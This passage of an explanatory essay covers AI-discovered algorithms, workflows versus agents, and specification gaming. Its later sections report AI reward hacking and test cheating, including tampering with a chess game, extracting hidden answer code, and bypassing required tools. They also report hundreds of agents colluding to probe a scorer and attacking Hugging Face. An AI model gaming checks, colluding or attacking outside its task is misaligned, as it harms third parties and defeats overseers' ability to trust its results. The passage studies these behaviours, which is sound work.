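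AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for dividing up the matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models. The multiplications ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with one designed by experts, cutting Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits to remove from a chip circuit, though Google's existing design software independently found them at a later stage.

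### Heuristics for classical planners

The classical planners in the 360-task comparison used the same heuristics in every domain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, who ran that comparison, had tried domain-specific heuristics earlier in 2025, in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. They asked a language model for several Python heuristics for one domain, tested each on practice tasks, and kept the best. They didn't give the model the scores of its earlier attempts, so the heuristics did not evolve.

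An ordinary search then used the chosen heuristic to plan. A bad heuristic can slow the search down but can't produce an invalid plan, because the search checks every action. The new heuristics solved many more unseen tasks than the best general-purpose ones and did about as well as the strongest method for learning a heuristic from data. They did so in a slow Python planner, while their competitors used highly optimised C++.

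As with bin packing, this comparison is between specialized and general-purpose algorithms, but a language model can write a specialized heuristic for a new domain in minutes.

### A learning rule discovered by learning

People have also designed the rules by which AI systems learn, such as the loss that AlphaZero's network reduces. In *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a reinforcement-learning rule that a machine had discovered. The rule is a neural network that takes in what an agent observed, did and predicted, and outputs targets for the agent's next policy and predictions. They let many agents learn with the rule on 57 Atari games, then adjusted the rule so that its agents would earn more reward. This took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores.

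The discovered rule scored higher on the Atari games than every published hand-designed rule, including MuZero's. Because it was developed on those games, new ones are a fairer test. It also beat the published rules on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to develop it. A second version, developed on 103 environments, did better than the first on several other tests but fell slightly short of MuZero on Sokoban.

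Unlike FunSearch's programs, this rule can't be read as code, although people can copy it and use it to train new agents. It also keeps some conventional parts chosen by people, including an estimate of the value of each action. The experiment is strong evidence that a machine can improve on hand-designed learning rules when it can test new ones on thousands of hours of simulated games. That much testing would be hard to provide for most work outside a simulator.

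### Faster training code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

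Anthropic reported these figures itself, and nobody outside the company has checked them. It warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't translate into a speed-up of real training. Comparing models on the same task is more informative, and it shows rapid progress. The human figure is weak evidence of how far a person could get in a week.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of finding better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had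 chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

### Comparing evolution with simpler searches

AlphaEvolve and its imitators have many parts, and their developers rarely compare them with something simple. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did so on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Random sampling asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those with high scores. Since AlphaEvolve isn't public, they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and gave each method $20 per problem. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and random sampling on four. These are three of the problems,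 and higher scores are better in all of them:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because none of the $20 searches came near 592, the record before AlphaEvolve. When Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution in AlphaEvolve, so that the language model always started from the same program, its results on this problem and on matrix multiplication became clearly worse. Evolution may matter mainly on hard problems with large budgets, where a good answer needs many successive improvements. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem,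 so their experiment can't show whether this is true. However, *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source project, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

A language model's changes aren't always better than random ones. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares several ways of designing codes that protect quantum computers from errors. One measure was the total number of qubits (units of quantum information) protected across eight layouts. A conventional genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the good ones, scored 1,037 after testing 14,000 candidates. The language model's best designs scored 704 after 213,000 tests.

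But a code that stores many qubits may protect them poorly. On a measure that also counts protection, the language model's best code scored 12.0. On two layouts where the language model had failed, a genetic algorithm found working codes, but none scored above 4.0.

In the same experiment, the language model's search evaluated each code with a fast estimate of how well it protected its qubits. Exact calculations later showed that the estimate was often too high, so the search had favoured some codes for protection they didn't have. AlphaEvolve avoids this problem in matrix multiplication by rounding every coefficient to a whole or half number and checking the resulting method exactly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also say that FunSearch needs an evaluator that is fast and gives partial credit. A proof that only passes or fails gives the search very little to improve on.

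### How people set up the search

The people who set up a search also decide how good its answers can be. Gideoni and colleagues studied an inequality where the aim is to prove the lowest possible bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three of their own methods reached the same figure. The researchers then rewrote the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement almost 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. In terms of the containment argument, the three searches had almost no shortfall left on the original problem, and only a person's change to the problem improved the best reachable score.

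Hints in the instructions also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for the circle problem include advice to place larger circles near the middle and the name of a suitable optimisation package. The system found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three with a plain description of the problem. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which telling the system about a relevant theorem could make the difference between a new result and no progress.

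Defining the problem can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting their goals, constraints and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. Often they discovered a missing constraint only when the system returned a program that violated it.

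## Do agents that choose their own steps beat fixed workflows?

The programs that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produce run without a language model, but much office work needs one for every case, because it involves reading a letter, answering a customer or interpreting a rule. Developers can still set the method in advance by building a workflow, in which code sets the order of the model's calls and the model only carries out each step. An agent instead chooses its own steps.

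A workflow can include branches and rules for retrying a failed step. But the model doesn't choose the overall sequence, as the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to start with workflows, which are cheaper and easier to test, and move to agents only when a task needs decisions that nobody can plan beforehand. The evidence for this advice is fairly good for older models and mixed for newer ones.

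### One task done both ways

RuleArena, a set of tests of how well AI systems apply written rules, includes airline bookings where the system must add baggage fees to the ticket price. In an invented example, the ticket costs $300, the first bag $40 and the second $50, and any bag over 23 kg costs another $100. A passenger writes that she has bags of 20 kg and 26 kg, so the correct total is $490.

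A workflow could do this in two steps:

1. The language model reads the message and returns the ticket price and the weights in a fixed format.
2. An ordinary program applies the fee rules and adds up the total.

An agent usually works in a ReAct loop (from "reason" and "act"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023. The model writes down what it should do next, calls a tool, observes the result, and repeats this until it can answer. With the same reader and calculator as tools, an agent might go through four rounds:

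| Round | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fees depend on the bags | Use the reader | $300 ticket, bags of "20 kg" and "26 kg" |
| 2 | The calculator can find the total | Use the calculator | Error, weights must be numbers |
| 3 | The units caused the error | Use the calculator with 20 and 26 | $490 |
| 4 | Nothing else is missing | Answer $490 | |

The agent recovered from an error that would have stopped a workflow with no rule for it. If the fees had depended on the passenger's frequent-flyer status, the agent could also have asked her about it, whereas a workflow would ask only if its programmer had planned for it. But the agent could have skipped the calculator and added the fees wrongly.

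It also used the model five times, four times to choose actions and once to read the message, while the workflow used it once. The cost of an agent rises quickly with the number of rounds because the model rereads the whole history each time. If the instructions take p tokens and each round adds t more, then over n rounds the model reads

np + t × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

tokens. With p = 1,000 and t = 500, four rounds take 7,000 tokens and twenty rounds take 115,000.

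### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared workflows and agents on 19 tasks, including tax returns, medical records and logic puzzles. Over about six weeks, they built a workflow for each task and improved it on practice cases. They then gave the same tools to an agent in a ReAct loop. Some tools were ordinary programs, and others were "pseudo-tools", which pass one part of the problem to a separate model call that receives only that part. The researchers also tested a single model call with no tools. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, throughout.

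These are some of the results, as the share of correct answers:

| Task | Workflow | Agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Questions on financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Medical records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Retail customer service (tau-bench) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Word problems with tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
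| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Looking up penguins in a table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The workflow scored higher on 12 tasks and the agent on seven. The workflow was cheaper on all 19.

Customer service seems the most natural task for an agent, because customers' replies are hard to predict. The agent won on tau-bench, which tests customer service, but its lead was only about two of the 54 test cases. Most of its other wins came on short puzzles. On questions about a table of penguins, a single model call beat both the agent and the fixed workflow, probably because the model could read the answer off the table and extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes.

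Kumar and colleagues found that the agents were fragile, with tool calls that often failed because of faulty syntax or unsuitable inputs. The agents could in principle have called the same tools in the same order as the workflow, so most of their deficit was shortfall under the containment argument.

However, the agent got a standard prompt, while people had spent weeks building their knowledge of each task into its workflow. The researchers also wrote better prompts for the single call, which raised its average from 0.47 to 0.56, equal to the agent's, at less than a third of the cost. Much of the improvement came from prompts that described a procedure to follow, and without those the average was only 0.50. A good part of the workflows' advantage may therefore come from their procedures, which people can also explain to an agent in words.

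### Giving the agent the procedure

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, did give the model the procedure. They wrote flowcharts for three kinds of customer-service conversation. In the workflow version, a program kept track of the current box in the flowchart and gave the model only the instructions for that box. Wherever the flowchart branched, the program made an extra call to the model to choose the branch. In the agent version, the model had the whole flowchart in its prompt and kept track of its own place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than DeepSeek-V3.1, ran both versions, and another copy of Claude played the customer. There were 200 conversations for each version of each task:

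| Task | Boxes in flowchart | Workflow failures | Agent failures | Workflow cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24% | 11.5% | $0.077 | $0.103 |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 9% | 0.5% | $0.054 | $0.076 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 17% | 5% | $0.174 | $0.223 |

The workflow failed mainly at the branches. When it misclassified an insurance claim at the start, it then asked the wrong questions and assessed the wrong cover. In one travel conversation, it asked the same question three times before offering any options. The agent could take into account where the conversation was heading and avoided most of these mistakes, but it cost more because its prompt repeated the whole flowchart at every turn.

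Claude also judged the conversations, so the scores may be biased toward text that Claude wrote without constraints. Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the conversations again. The agent was significantly better on 11 of 15 measures and the workflow on none, although the agent's advantage in sounding natural nearly disappeared.

This agent had little freedom, since people had written every step and the model decided only when to move between them. The workflow it beat was also fairly crude, because Dennis and colleagues turned each box of the flowchart directly into a step, whereas Kumar and colleagues had refined their workflows and replaced some model calls with exact code. The two results are compatible, since Kumar and colleagues' carefully tuned workflow beat an agent with a standard prompt, while Dennis and colleagues' simple workflow lost to a well-instructed agent with a better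 model. Neither study compared a carefully tuned workflow with a well-instructed agent.

A company with a settled procedure can also train a small model to follow it. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters reached 87 to 98% of the quality of a leading model with the procedure in its prompt, while costing 128 to 462 times less per conversation.

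Dividing up the work can also help with more technical tasks. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tested three language models on factory scheduling problems, which they had to formulate mathematically and then turn into working code. A direct call to the model succeeded in 14.8% of runs, a single agent in 33.3%, and a workflow with several specialised agents in 59.3%. The single agent and the workflow both formulated the problem correctly in about 78% of runs, so the workflow's lead over the single agent came entirely from fewer coding mistakes. The workflow took 43% more time and used 66% more tokens than the single agent.

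### Workflows that a model wrote

Kumar and colleagues also had models, rather than people, design both the tools and the workflows. A model read records of earlier attempts, labelled each step of the reasoning (for example, checking a suspect's alibi), and merged similar labels. It then converted up to five common kinds of step into pseudo-tools. Over several rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved a workflow built from these tools. In each round it received the code, some failed cases and the history of earlier changes, and proposed a revision. The system kept the revision if it got more of the training cases right.

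On eight tasks, the model-written workflows averaged 0.76 and the hand-made ones 0.55:

| Task | Hand-made workflow | Model-written workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Tracking objects | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Assigning people to teams | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Planning meetings | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Planning trips | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Basketball contract rules | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Medical formulas | 0.81 | 0.80 |
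| Medical scoring rules | 0.50 | 0.51 |

More than four-fifths of the gain comes from two tasks, planning meetings and planning trips. On these, the final workflow never called a language model. Gemini had written ordinary Python programs that picked out the facts by matching patterns in the text and then searched for a plan that fitted them. These programs bypassed the tools the workflow was supposed to use. On the other six tasks, the average rose only from 0.63 to 0.68.

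The researchers classed this as "reward hacking" because the score counted correct answers and did not require the tools. It was also a sensible way to plan a trip, since an exact search suits the problem better than a language model's reasoning. Most such programs also worked on new test cases. But a program that matches patterns relies on the questions having similar wording, and a real customer may phrase a request differently. Some of the programs ran to hundreds of steps, which makes them hard to inspect, although a workflow of this kind is meant to be easy to inspect.

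The model-written workflows' average of 0.76 is probably too high, because the researchers reported each workflow's best round and chose that round using the same cases that produced its score. The hand-made workflows' scores came from separate test cases.

Still, the experiment separates the question of who chooses the method from the question of when it is chosen. A model-written workflow is fixed before it runs, but a model chose the method. When workflows beat agents, it may be because choosing a method once and testing it works better than choosing again at every step, whether a person or a model makes the choice.

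*OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a new workflow for every question. On 120 questions that mixed programming, mathematics and reading comprehension, it scored 89.6%, compared with 71.5% for the best competing system. AFlow, which searches for a single workflow for the whole mixture, scored 90% on programming and zero on everything else, so one fixed workflow can fail badly on varied work.

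The size of the lead is less convincing, because Cheng and colleagues' system uses feedback that a user can't provide without already knowing the answer. The system scores its answer to a question. If the answer is wrong, the model repairs the workflow and the system tries the same question again.

### Repairing software

Software repair has the longest record of competition between workflows and agents. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, the system receives a description and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes.

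In 2024, most developers working on automated code repair were building agents that could browse, edit and run the code as they chose. Agentless, from the University of Illinois, instead followed three fixed stages, locating the faulty code, writing candidate repairs (patches) and using tests to select one. It rivalled the agents of the time. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of the problems in a pipeline of this kind and 49.0% as an agent.

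The pipeline had more attempts, however. It generated 40 patches and 40 tests for each problem, while the agent submitted one solution. Yang and colleagues chose between patches with this score:

score = (failing tests fixed ÷ all failing tests) + (passing tests preserved ÷ all passing tests)

Suppose the model's tests include 10 that fail on the original code and 40 that pass. A patch that fixes 8 and breaks nothing scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. A patch that fixes all 10 but breaks 10 others scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the pipeline submits the first patch.

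The paper's own model, Kimi-Dev, solved 60.4% of the problems in the pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests, but only 48.0% with one of each. After further training on about 5,000 records of an agent at work, it solved 48.6% as an agent with a single attempt, so the two designs did about as well as each other with equal attempts. The agent seemed to have more room to improve, because it solved 74.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%.

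Yang and colleagues also found that first training a model on the separate stages of the fixed pipeline made it a better agent. It then needed about a fiftieth as much agent training to match the best single-attempt score of a model that hadn't learned the stages. The stages gave it frequent, clear feedback on finding and fixing faults, whereas an agent gets that feedback only at the end of a long attempt.

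With stronger models, agents then scored well above the best pipeline result in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% as an agent, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7%. Chunqiu Steven Xia, who had led the work on Agentless, then turned to agents. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with only a command line and writes its own tools as it works. After every step, the model is prompted to consider whether a new tool would help. For one problem, it wrote a program to display an unusual type of library catalogue file in readable form. With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.2% for the same agent without self-written tools, and cost two cents more per problem.

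The effect of letting a model write its own tools depended heavily on the model. On a sample of 50 problems, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 62% to 76% but cut the much smaller GPT-5-Nano's from 44% to 14%. Xia and colleagues found that GPT-5-Nano didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

None of this proves that an agent is now better than a pipeline with the same model, because these papers don't run the newest models in the old pipeline. The benchmark is also flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A gap of a few points between two agents near 75% therefore means little. The rise from about 50% to over 70% is harder to dismiss, although some of it may be memory, since the audit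 also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

### The software around the model

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what the model can remember. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are one example. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The fewer actions the player needs compared with people, the higher the score.

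ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. The two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large at the maximum setting, 62.7% against 98.6%. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

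OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem two months earlier, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in recommending its own settings, but ARC Prize's later results support the same conclusion.

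Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

Astra chose its own actions with both harnesses, so its freedom to choose doesn't explain the 36-point gap between them. That gap is more than four times the average gap between workflows and agents in the study by Kumar and colleagues, so a poor harness could easily make agents look worse than workflows. A workflow depends less on the model's memory because its code records what has already happened.

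The harness also matters in ordinary office work. In *DocOps* (2026), a set of document-editing tests, several open models did much better with a general-purpose harness called Terminus-2 than with a fixed set of document tools, though the document tools were the cheapest option. Even the strong models struggled with long jobs. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.725 on the simplest level of tasks and 0.237 on the hardest, where it had to keep track of many connected changes.

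ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game. An agent that can do this can use its own judgement and also write a fixed algorithm when it needs one.

### What companies use

Companies have mostly chosen workflows. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with systems in use or on trial, and surveyed people working on 86 others. Their definition of "agent" includes workflows. Of the 20 teams, 16 used structured workflows, and only one let its system explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. In the survey, 68% of the systems ran fewer than 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% fewer than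 five.

One of the 20 systems helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each part but can't change the order. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately limited their systems' freedom to keep them reliable and easy to supervise.

These choices are weak evidence about which design performs better. Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their system with existing software or human staff, let alone with a different kind of agent. The researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts. They collected the data between April and November 2025, before the release of the models that produced the best recent results, and some companies may have given their systems more freedom since then.

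The reason for caution may still apply after these figures are out of date. A programming agent can run the code and its tests to find out within minutes whether a change worked, but most other work has no such quick check. An insurer may discover that its system made a bad decision only when the company loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.

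## Does the same freedom produce strategies nobody wanted?

Software tests give an agent quick feedback, but they measure only what people thought to test. The agent may raise its score in a way nobody intended, for example by changing the tests instead of repairing the program. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. The model that bypassed its tools when writing workflows for planning trips did something like this, though most of its plans were still correct. In other cases the score rises while the result people wanted gets worse.

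### How more options can lead to a worse result

Suppose the delivery company scores its system by the number of parcels recorded as delivered per hour. What the company really wants is for customers to receive their parcels. In this invented example, the system might use four strategies. The stated score is the one the company measures, and the intended score is the one it would give if it could see everything that happened:

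| Strategy | Stated score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive to the nearest address | 80 | 80 |
| Plan the route around the traffic | 90 | 90 |
| Leave parcels on doorsteps without ringing | 95 | 60 |
| Record every parcel as delivered and stay at the depot | 100 | 0 |

The system always picks the available strategy with the highest stated score. If it can only follow the nearest-address rule, the company gets 80. If it can also plan around traffic, the company gets 90, so the extra freedom helps. Once it can also choose whether to ring the bell, it switches to leaving deliveries on doorsteps, which raises the stated score to 95 but lowers the intended score to 60. If it can also edit the delivery records, it gets a perfect stated score without delivering anything.

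Let S be the set of strategies a system can use, U(s) the stated score of a strategy s, and V(s) its intended score. The system picks the strategy s* with the highest U. If S grows into a larger set S′, the containment argument guarantees that

max U over S′ ≥ max U over S

but nothing similar holds for V(s*).

A system's failure to find a strategy can therefore protect people. If a poorly trained system never learns to edit the records, it will go on delivering parcels. Longer training or a more capable model can remove that protection, even if the objective stays the same.

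A larger set also contains more good strategies, but bad ones can still win. The stated score can be treated as the intended score plus an error, and choosing the highest stated score favours strategies whose error is large and positive. If intended scores and errors are unrelated and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical strategy is real and half is error. Extra options still help in that case, but the real improvement is on average only half the improvement in the stated score. Extra options do serious damage when a few strategies have enormous errors, as the last one in the table does, because a thorough search will find those strategies and rank them first.

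This explains why specification gaming hardly came up in the board games. In chess, the result of the game is exactly what the programmers wanted to improve. AlphaEvolve's matrix methods were also safe from it because they were checked exactly, unlike the quantum codes, which a language model's search scored with a fast estimate.

### A circuit that became a radio

Specification gaming is much older than language models. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe an experiment in which an evolutionary program connected real transistors to try to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular, repeating signal. One of the winning circuits output such a signal only because it had become a radio receiver and was picking up waves from nearby computers. Graham-Rowe reported in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (2002) that the result had stunned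 engineers.

Bird and Layzell considered this a kind of success, because the program had built a new sensor that nobody had designed. They pointed out that they had not restricted the components to particular roles, and that the program tested each circuit in a real room. A simulator would have included only what its programmers put in, probably not the computers on the next desk. But the circuit was useless as an oscillator, since it would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers.

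In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from cases like this that a powerful enough search can surprise its users without any agent being involved. He was responding to the suggestion that powerful AI would be safer as a tool, which searches for a solution and hands it over, than as an agent that pursues goals in the world. The evolutionary program found a strategy that the experimenters had overlooked just by comparing scores, with no plans and no knowledge of the room.

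A tool still has one advantage because people can examine its answer before they use it. How much this helps depends on whether they can understand the answer. Even one of FunSearch's short bin-packing rules was hard to explain, and a design from a far more powerful search might be much harder to check.

Game-playing agents provide many other examples. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to run away endlessly when nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. An agent playing Pong with a reward learned from human judgements kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes such behaviour as unintended but typically harmless.

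### More capable agents and faulty rewards

These examples don't show whether more capable systems are more likely to game their objectives. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different abilities on each, and measured how well the agents did on the intended reward. They defined an agent's optimisation power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", which is close to the set S in the example above. They varied it mainly by making the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

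In one task, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The aim was to keep average journey times short, but the reward was the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

In an invented example, 20 cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and letting one more car merge would slow everyone to 20 m/s. If the car merges, the average speed is 20 m/s and everyone takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it waits for ten minutes instead, the average speed during the wait is 500 ÷ 21, or about 23.8 m/s, so the stated reward, average speed, is higher. The other drivers each take 40 seconds, but the waiting car takes 640, which raises the average journey time to about 69 seconds.

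For five of the nine faulty rewards, larger networks did better on the stated reward and worse on the intended one. In four of those five, the intended reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. Longer training, finer control and better observations often had a similar effect. The stated and intended rewards were usually positively correlated even where gaming occurred, so checking that the two rise together may falsely reassure a developer.

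Some of the five cases are debatable. One agent managed a simulated epidemic with a reward that ignored political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because early restrictions may be unpopular. Another agent gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but spent more on insulin, which is worse only for a patient who cares more about the cost. The motorway case is much more convincing, since nobody wants a car to stay on the slip road.

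The other four rewards caused no such harm. In the Atari game Riverraid, for example, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also got higher ordinary game scores because they flew better. A few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. The researchers made all nine rewards faulty on purpose, so harm in five of the nine doesn't show how often real objectives go wrong.

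Later in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied the same problem in language models. They improved a model's answers against a learned reward, while a larger reward model stood in for human judges. When they picked the best of many answers by the learned reward, the judges' score followed a curve of roughly this form:

judges' score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score rises until d = α ÷ (2β) and then falls. If α were 2 and β were 0.5, the score would peak at d = 2, and all of the improvement would be gone by d = 4. Some optimisation against an imperfect objective is therefore useful, but too much is harmful.

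Language-model agents can also change the situation that produces their score. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told reasoning models to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were, and some of the models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. The models had no reasonable chance of winning with legal moves, but their access to the computer running the game gave them a strategy that could work. AlphaZero could not have done this, because its only possible actions were moves on the board.

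### Two time horizons for the same model

Cheating can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses an approach that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software.

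The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure comes from counting anything that passed the test as a success, and the lowest from counting only work done within the rules. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures reliable.

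The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating runs doesn't solve this problem. It left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so Sol must have cheated in every recorded attempt at them. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so it did not treat the 270-hour figure as a serious measure of ability.

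### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular weakness and return a code as proof. Hundreds instead attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had shared information on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

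The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the required way. Agents with an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer checked only the code, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting it. But they had read the test's research paper and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the code.

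The agents therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026) also lists understanding the scorer as the most common reason agents wrote down for joining, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary of the findings. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway.

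This fits the idea of choosing the strategy with the highest stated score, with two complications. The agents were trying to satisfy a scorer that did not exist, so their behaviour depended on what they believed the objective was. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a system maximising only its own score would not do. One researcher suggested that OpenAI's training for collaboration might explain this, but the investigators did not examine how the behaviour developed.

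Working together also gave the agents more strategies to choose from. The investigators believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. The group had still not found a general way to fool the imagined scorer when most of the leading agents abruptly stopped running.

The details may be unreliable because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making several mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning is also only partial evidence of why it acted. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the incident is weaker evidence about the models people actually use.

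### Attacks that nobody requested

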